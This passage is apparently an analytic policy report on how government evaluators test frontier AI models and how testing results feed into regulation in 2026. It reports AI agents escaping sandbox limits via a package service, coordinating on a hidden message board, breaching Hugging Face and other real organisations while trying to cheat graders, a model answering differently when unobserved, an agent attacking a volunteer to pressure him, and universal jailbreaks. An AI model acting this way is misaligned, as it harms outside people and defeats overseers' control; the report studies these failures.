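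OpenAI reports that, across its own alignment evaluations, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This and AISI's seemingly contradictory result can both be true, because OpenAI was describing its evaluations as a whole, while AISI concentrated on hard hacking tasks modelled on earlier incidents. A company that wanted Astra for office work might reasonably care more about OpenAI's finding, but one that planned to run it unsupervised for days on a difficult security problem should care more about AISI's.

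### From a simulated attack to a real one

Simulation awareness and evaluation awareness can distort test results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a simulation may do things it would never do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. If it also works out that the testers are watching for misconduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test understates the danger.

If Astra's reasoning correctly treated the whole setting as invented, there is a case for discounting its simulated attack as something like a move in a game. Anthropic is cautious about its own reconstructions because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

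Mythos 5, though, said the same in July about people who were real. A model that attacks whatever it labels as simulated is safe only if it applies the label correctly, and Mythos 5's errors all favoured continuing the attack. Astra's attacks also violated the limits of its task, whether or not they could hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. This seems right, provided nobody treats the percentage as a forecast of behaviour in use.

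The July incident allows a rough comparison between simulated and real behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs on the live internet and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its simulated runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3% and 7%. The simulation ranked the two models correctly and gave rates two to three times as high as the real ones. But Sol's real figure rests on a single run, the two measures differ, and AISI designed the scenarios after the incident, to reproduce it. No one has yet shown that a simulation can predict such behaviour in advance.

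Ordinary use differs even more from these tests. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released products have safeguards that these tests lacked. AISI says its findings concern cybersecurity challenges and may not extend to other work. But something similar has happened outside a test. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change to a widely used software library. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to make him change his mind.

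### Better tests and other evidence

AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. This should reduce false alarms from models that play along with an obvious fiction, and false reassurance from models that recognise a test. But realistic simulations are expensive to build, and they need to become more realistic as models get better at finding flaws. A simulated website, for example, has to convince an agent that may spend hours examining it.

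Evaluators can also build tests from known incidents. AISI used lessons from earlier incidents to design its Astra test, and believes it could scale the method up substantially. Anthropic now includes a hacking challenge with no permitted solution in its pre-release checks. Such tests should catch a repeat of what happened in July. They are less likely to catch new kinds of failure, and AISI calls finding these "an urgent and open technical question".

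Tests built from ordinary usage would cover more of what people ask for. OpenAI forecasts common kinds of misbehaviour by replaying real conversations, which has an advantage because most of the model's input is genuine. This method is harder to apply to agents, because once an agent takes an action that nobody took in the original session, the testers have to simulate what happens next.

Almost everything AISI learned about why Mythos 5 attacked came from the model's reasoning text and its answers to questions. Reasoning text has become less reliable as evidence of why a model behaves as it does. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. OpenAI made a similar claim in August about a model that had exploited a real website, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber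 tests*. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

A model's answers to questions have a similar weakness. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might do harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the reply. Evaluators can learn from that difference, but it also means that the answers may depend on who the model expects to read them.

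Examining a model's internal calculations might avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic tried this on the transcript of Mythos 5's earlier incident and found weak signs that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state indicated. The company treated this as supporting evidence and relied mainly on reading transcripts and replaying them with changes. Government evaluators would need deeper access to the models to examine internal calculations themselves.

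## What the record shows about risks found and missed

Government evaluators have tested leading models for about three years, and outsiders can now compare some of their findings with what the models later did. This comparison gives a fair idea of what testing catches but a poor idea of what it misses. An incident counts as a miss only if the evaluator had tested that model for that danger, and for most of the 2026 incidents there is no public record of whether anyone had.

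### Dangers that evaluators found

The best-documented discoveries concern ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser and other software for its user (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 17 July 2025). CAISI used early access to the product to learn how it worked, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

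CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI did good work, but this apparently wasn't a success for testing before release, because customers already had the product. CAISI did the work in July, so customers were probably exposed for two weeks at most before it found the problem.

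In May 2025, AISI began testing whether people could get round the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor conversations. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some describing ways to get harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to beat the whole system. It set off so many warnings while developing them that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account.

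The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this sort of work partly as a way to help developers strengthen their systems. That suits flaws a company can repair, but an ability the model has learned is much harder to remove.

AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show the limits of repairing safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in every round of testing, often within hours, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which are techniques that get a model to answer many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of skill. AISI found these jailbreaks even though OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on its own automated search for them.

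By launch on 9 July 2026, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. This was reasonable, because AISI had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Real attackers would probably take longer to find the same weaknesses, because they lack some of the help AISI's testers had, including live feedback on how OpenAI's filters had labelled each attempt.

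Transformer also credits AISI with finding several of the vulnerabilities described in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both of which the US government later blocked through export controls. It reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but CAISI's findings aren't public. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

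These successes come from a favorably biased sample, because companies chose which findings to publish and have more reason to publish a flaw they have fixed than a danger they decided to accept. Still, AISI in particular has repeatedly found serious weaknesses that remained after companies had done their own testing.

### Incidents that came to light late

The most serious incident of 2026 began at OpenAI in July, when the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hard hacking tasks. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service that fetched software packages from outside.

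OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the trouble started two months earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent used the service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident in Artifactory on 5 July didn't know that agents were using it as a message board. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the hacking tests resumed.

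By 8 July the agents had built another. Two days later, one of them found and shared Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. On 11 July agents used unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers, and over the next two days they spread through its systems. METR, which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. Early news coverage had described two.

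The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July, nine days after the break-in and more than seven weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

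It is harder to say whether a government evaluator missed anything. The main attacker was an in-house research model that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The company's accounts mention no government test of the model, and under a system of pre-release testing, nobody would have had a reason to test it.

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, in a smaller role. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. AISI had tested Sol before release, and the results now look like a partial warning. Sol completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also tried to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's hacking tests. When AISI gave it an impossible task, it used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

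OpenAI published those findings on 9 July, two days before the break-in, which happened under similar conditions, with a hard hacking task, no evident solution and a way to reach outside systems. AISI had not reported that Sol would break into another company, and its 12% figure for Sol was an improvement on GPT-5.5's 15%. Another AISI test found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research. A reader of the system card could reasonably have concluded that Sol cut corners, but would have had little reason to expect it to help break into a real company's servers.

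In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. AISI had tested Mythos 5, but there is no public record of a government test for this behaviour before the breaches.

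Two other incidents took months to come out. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, but this wasn't confirmed until September. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August. Again, it isn't public whether a government evaluator had tested the models involved for this kind of behaviour.

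### The cases in one table

The table lists the successes first, then groups the other cases by the four ways to miss a risk. It also includes Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from AISI before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI can still find problems in a later review, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

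| Kind of case | Model or incident | Government test and risk | What the evaluator reported | What appeared later, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger found | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | CAISI: product security | Two flaws; combined attack worked about half the time | OpenAI fixed them in one business day, apparently within weeks of release |
| Danger found | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | AISI: safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen vulnerabilities | Not public |
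| Danger found | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | AISI: vulnerabilities; CAISI: not public | AISI: several vulnerabilities; CAISI: not public | Mythos 5 acted against real people in AISI's own tests about seven weeks after release |
| Model not tested | OpenAI's in-house model in the Hugging Face attack | None public | Not public | Break-in on 11 July; OpenAI made the link nine days later |
| Model not tested | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None by AISI before release; American tests not public | Not public | AISI published results within eight weeks: attempted attacks on outsiders in 0.3% of runs |
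| Risk only partly covered | GPT-5.6 Sol in the Hugging Face attack | AISI: hacking ability, cheating, sabotage | Strong hacking; cheating in 12% of samples | Sol joined the attack within days of the system card |
| Test failed to detect the danger | No established case | – | – | – |
| Danger found but not removed | GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards | AISI: cyber misuse | Universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI worked to block those reported; AISI expected more |
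| Not enough information | Anthropic's three breaches | Not public for this behaviour | Not public | Disclosed three to four months after the first |
| Not enough information | Gemini's entry into three companies | Not public | Not public | Confirmed three to five months later |
| Not enough information | Medicare portal | Not public | Not public | OpenAI learned of it six to ten weeks later |

Some of these labels are debatable. OpenAI did act on AISI's jailbreaks, so its failure in the GPT-5.6 case was much milder than ignoring a warning would have been. One could also argue that AISI detected Sol's tendency to break rules and that OpenAI should have taken more care with it in July. The clearest failure to act on a finding happened wholly within OpenAI, whose staff saw the agents misbehave in late May.

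Government tests may have missed dangers they were looking for, even though the row is empty. Outsiders could confirm a miss only if evaluators had published a finding of no danger and the same version of the model was later involved in an incident of that kind. Evaluators rarely publish such definite findings. AISI usually says that a model can attack "at least" a certain sort of network, which a later attack on a harder target wouldn't contradict.

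### Why nobody can calculate a miss rate

Nobody can calculate the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous models that evaluators pass, because that requires a count of all dangerous models, including any that evaluators failed to recognize.

Outsiders also lack the results. CAISI hasn't said what most of its 40-plus evaluations found, and the NSA's assessments are classified. AISI publishes far more, but not a full list of the models it has tested and what it found on each risk.

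Counting known incidents doesn't establish how often evaluations miss dangerous models. Suppose CAISI had done 40 evaluations and no model had later caused a known incident that its test should have predicted. By the formula for zero events, up to 7% of the evaluations could still be misses, assuming every miss comes to light. If only half do, the limit is 14%. Both figures are shares of all evaluations, not of dangerous models. If 8 of the 40 models were dangerous, the test could miss up to 31% of dangerous models and still have a clean record on those 8.

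Misses may not come to light quickly. The delays in the Gemini and Anthropic cases suggest that several months without bad news is weak evidence that a model is safe, especially when the developer's own monitoring may not notice the problem. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first discovered the attack on its servers, for example. A criminal who used a model successfully would have reason to hide it, and a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has yet tried to use.

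Successful tests also make the record harder to interpret. When a company repairs a flaw that AISI has reported, nobody finds out whether an attacker would have discovered it. Some tests don't produce a clear pass or fail. METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks that it didn't consider its measurement of the model's ability robust. If the model later proved dangerous, counting that result as a pass would make the test look worse than it was, while leaving it out would make the test look better.

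### Public tests and secret ones

The US government has made this record harder to assemble. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports on AI models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from The Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

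Members of both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He accepts the NSA's role and argues that CAISI's published work helps American researchers and warns businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models. CAISI had evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April, according to NIST. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the restriction by 1 September (Khanna, 2026).

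The fullest case for publication comes from Jake Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that models are improving faster than anyone's ability to check them. He would keep the classified cyber benchmark but have CAISI publish a second set of evaluations, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace AI-made material. CAISI would report what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Government agencies could then require such evidence from companies that want to sell to them.

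Taylor also thinks evaluators should work alongside developers' engineers. He compares current practice to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when a failure shows that something went wrong but not at which step. He regrets that the team he helped build had neither the money nor the access to work this way. His proposal is relevant to the Hugging Face attack because the first signs appeared in training and in a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

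Taylor defends publishing tests against the objection that it shows adversaries what to evade, arguing that cryptographers settled this question long ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, and people trust them partly because outside experts have tried to break them.

That is a good argument for publishing methods, but not for publishing everything an evaluator knows. A cipher can safely be public because its users keep their keys secret, but a hacking challenge has no such key. Once its solution is online, a developer may train on it, deliberately or not, so the score becomes a poor measure of a model's hacking ability. The Hugging Face agents searched for such solutions. A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish until the company has blocked it, and a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous for much longer. A developer who knew the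 NSA's threshold could also aim to stay just below it.

Evaluators should still disclose how many models they tested, for which broad risks, how many they flagged and how often they later revised those findings. AISI already publishes success rates and the main conditions of its tests while withholding some details. CAISI could do the same without publishing instructions for causing harm. Companies might be less willing to volunteer models if bad results became public, but publishing totals without naming companies would avoid most of this problem.

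Publishing more evaluation results wouldn't establish an error rate, because the results don't show which passes were wrong. Evaluators would have to measure separately how often they wrongly pass a model.

### How evaluators could measure their errors

Blind trials could test evaluators on models whose abilities an independent team already knows. The team might prepare 20 models, training 10 to have an ability that stays hidden unless the right prompt appears and leaving the other 10 without it. Evaluators would receive the models under neutral names, mixed in with their ordinary work, and would have the usual time and tools. They wouldn't know how many models had the ability. The team would then calculate what share of the 10 the evaluators caught, which is the sensitivity, and count how many of the others they wrongly flagged.

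Developers already measure their own filters in roughly this way. OpenAI put together hard examples of high-risk conversations and found that GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of those about biology and 80.6% of those about hacking. These figures show that publishing a miss rate is possible, although filtering dangerous conversations is a different task from evaluating whether a model is dangerous.

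A small trial would give only a rough answer. If evaluators caught 9 of 10 models, their measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a test catches at least 95% of such models, evaluators would have to catch 59 in a row. That would be expensive if each model needed weeks of expert work, but it might be feasible for the quick automated round.

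A trial could also show how much restricted access matters. One team might use the models only through a developer's servers, a second might also read their reasoning text, and a third might have the weights. If the team with the weights caught 9 models and a team without them caught 4, governments would have a much stronger argument for asking companies for more access.

The main weakness is that a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one acquired in ordinary training. A model trained to hide an ability also differs somewhat from one that detects on its own that it is being tested. For safety, the team would probably plant a harmless ability, such as skill at an obscure kind of puzzle, and success at finding it may not carry over to finding weapons-related abilities.

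OpenAI has a more realistic test case, the in-house model that led the Hugging Face attack. The company says it deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. Evaluators could run it through the tests that governments use before release, under far stricter isolation than it had in July. If it passed, those tests would have missed a model that broke into a real company. Testing one model can't show how often the tests miss dangerous ones, and running this one again carries some danger, but the result would be more convincing than any from an artificial example.

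Retesting old models with new methods is cheaper because it doesn't require training special models. Suppose an old method flagged 12 models as dangerous and a new method flags 15 from the same collection, including 10 of the original 12. If all the flags are right, the old method caught 10 of the new method's 15, which suggests a sensitivity of about 67%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Here it gives an estimate of 12 × 15 / 10 = 18 dangerous models, of which the two methods together found 17.

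The estimate assumes that the two methods miss models independently. If both tend to miss the same well-hidden dangers, there are more than 18 dangerous models, and the old method misses a larger share of them than estimated. Evaluators would also need to separate mistakes from later progress. A technique invented in 2027 might reveal an ability in a 2025 model that nobody could have found at the time. It would be unfair to call that an error in the original test, but the discovery would still matter to a regulator because the model may still be in use.

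When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range, the model's success showed that a harder test can reveal abilities in a model that evaluators have examined before. To make such retesting routine, evaluators would need to keep records of their original judgements and retain access to models that companies have withdrawn from sale.

### The comparison with drug approvals

Medicine gives a sense of how often risks emerge after approval, since regulators there have long had to approve products before all their dangers are known. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., JAMA, 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It counted a safety event whenever the manufacturer withdrew a drug for safety reasons, or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added its most serious type of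 warning to the label or issued a safety communication about a new risk.

Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event. The 123 events comprised 3 withdrawals, 61 of the serious warnings and 59 safety communications. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its deadline for a decision. AI evaluators working against a launch date may face a similar problem, although the study can't show that haste was the cause.

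The FDA approves drugs whose benefits outweigh their risks, and a new warning often leaves that judgement unchanged. The 32% figure is therefore not the FDA's false-negative rate, let alone an estimate for AI. Withdrawals are closer to what most people would call a mistaken approval, and they affected little more than 1% of the drugs. But the true rate of missed dangers could also be higher than 32%, because some side effects remain undiscovered.

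Drugs and AI models also differ as products. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, while companies update AI models and connect them to new tools. Drug companies must test on patients before they can sell, often in large randomised trials, but nobody can run a randomised trial of a catastrophic cyberattack. AI models also face attackers who search for ways to make them fail, and drugs do not. Harm from a drug mostly falls on the people who take it, so it builds up case by case and doctors can report it, whereas one successful misuse of an AI model could hurt many people who never used it.

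Timing may be the most awkward difference between drugs and AI models for AI evaluators. If dangers in AI models took as long to appear as those in drugs, most models would be obsolete before anyone learned what the tests had missed. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6. So far, AI incidents have surfaced faster than drug dangers, but any that take years to surface can't yet be in the record.

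Downing and colleagues could do their study without relying on the FDA to assess its own mistakes, because the agency publishes its approvals and the warnings that follow. Nobody outside the American government could do the same for CAISI, even after a decade, because the list of models it has passed isn't public.

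## How laws and orders turn test results into release decisions

An evaluator's finding affects a release only if somebody has the power to act on it and chooses to. The European Commission has had this power since August 2026. Several bills would give it to the US government, which has already stopped companies from offering models even though no law was written for that purpose. These regimes differ in who tests the model, what a bad result triggers, what happens if testing is late or inconclusive, and what a developer may do after a pass.

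### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 includes a model by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that leading models passed long ago. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other means.

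If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can use Article 93 to make the developer reduce the risk. The same article lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for refusing access alone. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

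These are strong powers, but none of them requires a company to wait for the AI Office's evaluation before selling a model in Europe. If the office is slow or can't reach a conclusion, sales continue. A favourable evaluation doesn't give the company permission to sell, because it never needed permission. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

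By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, and no fine or restriction under them seems to be public. This is weak evidence of how closely the AI Office is watching, because the office can ask for documents or open talks with a developer without announcing it. The Act allows for such talks before the office demands access or the Commission demands changes.

### State laws and the White House accord

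California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's law, SB 53, as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check the claims.

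Before releasing a model in California, a developer must publish a report with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

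California's law requires companies to disclose a bad test result, but the result doesn't automatically stop a release. Publishing it would still be awkward for a company, and the attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks its duties under the law. No state official has to approve a model before its release, so late or inconclusive government testing doesn't cause a delay.

California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for the state to set its own baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and order immediate shutdowns in an emergency. The state has already passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. Whether their approval should protect a developer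 in court is a separate question.

In September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now represents. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

On 3 December the companies that signed the AI accord met administration officials and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met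 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Companies have promised to meet the December deadline, but no law requires them to. The milestones also don't commit any company to delay a model that the auditor considers dangerous. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Under the accord, a company hires the auditor and decides what to do with the findings. The audits could still be useful if auditors get better access than CAISI does, but no government evaluator takes part.

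### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The accord and Executive Order 14409 are voluntary, but in 2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The main account of these decisions comes from Transformer, which relies partly on anonymous sources and Politico's reporting. Transformer wants CAISI to have more authority, so its claims about who influenced whom deserve some caution.

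Formally, the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, restricted Mythos and Fable by imposing export controls. These rules are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are an odd way to regulate a product's safety at home. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, complained that the department had resorted to an export law in an "embarrassing" way to temporarily hold back the models because of their hacking abilities, according to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu was arguing for a bill that would let the government shut down AI systems directly.

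According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Politico's list of officials involved in the first response also included the national cyber director and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, but nobody from CAISI.

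CAISI's head at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. On the Monday after the White House first responded, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while a National Economic Council official pushed for terms closer to what Sacks wanted.

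Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations "seem to have had little influence" on what happened. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Tests that finish days before a decision might have prompted it, or officials might already have made up their minds. CAISI's results aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them with what officials decided. Neither federal officials nor the companies have any legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would at least write CAISI's role into law and order a study of whether it needs more powers.

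Transformer also describes CAISI as peripheral to the decisions on GPT-5.6. There is more public evidence about this model, though it comes from Britain. AISI correctly reported universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI worked to block them. OpenAI then launched the model with American approval, although AISI expected to find more. American officials may have weighed AISI's finding and judged the remaining risk acceptable, or they may have given it no weight.

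The government did the reverse with Mythos and Fable, blocking models without publishing a finding against them. The advocacy group ARI (2026) said in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may overstate the handful of publicly known cases, but the complaint about criteria is fair. Without known criteria, developers can't tell what to fix, evaluators can't tell what to measure, and outsiders can't judge whether a block was a false positive.

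When Mythos 5 attacked real people during AISI's tests in July, officials had already restricted it because of its hacking ability. Nothing public suggests they foresaw that it would target outsiders unprompted, so the attacks don't clearly vindicate their decision.

### The bills in Congress

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the one closest to the existing order, the American AI Security Act, in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would make the NSA's review compulsory. Developers would have to give the agency a covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans before the model's first release, and again after any substantial modification.

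The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model if the government failed to finish the review in time. The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

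Three other proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals differ most in who tests the models and whether a developer needs permission in advance.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would "in effect" formalise what the Trump administration already does. Private organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing.

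The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November, in which they promised "targeted emergency authority" and civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed by early December. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.)

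The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, the main testing rules would apply to developers from around September 2028. By then, companies will probably have released several more generations of models under whatever rules exist before that date.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the three and the least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the precautions of very large developers, meaning those that over three years earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Smaller developers, above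 $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.

Verifiers would judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Because verifiers would weigh benefits as well as risks, two of them could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree on whether it should pass.

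The Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan has since revised it to let states keep stricter laws and to add rules on AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

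Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models. The evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of certain kinds within 72 hours. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model getting out of its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

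The draft therefore seems to rule out the kind of export control that took Anthropic's own models offline. Anthropic has an obvious interest in ruling out such controls, but so does any developer that wants to hear the case against its model before the model is taken offline.

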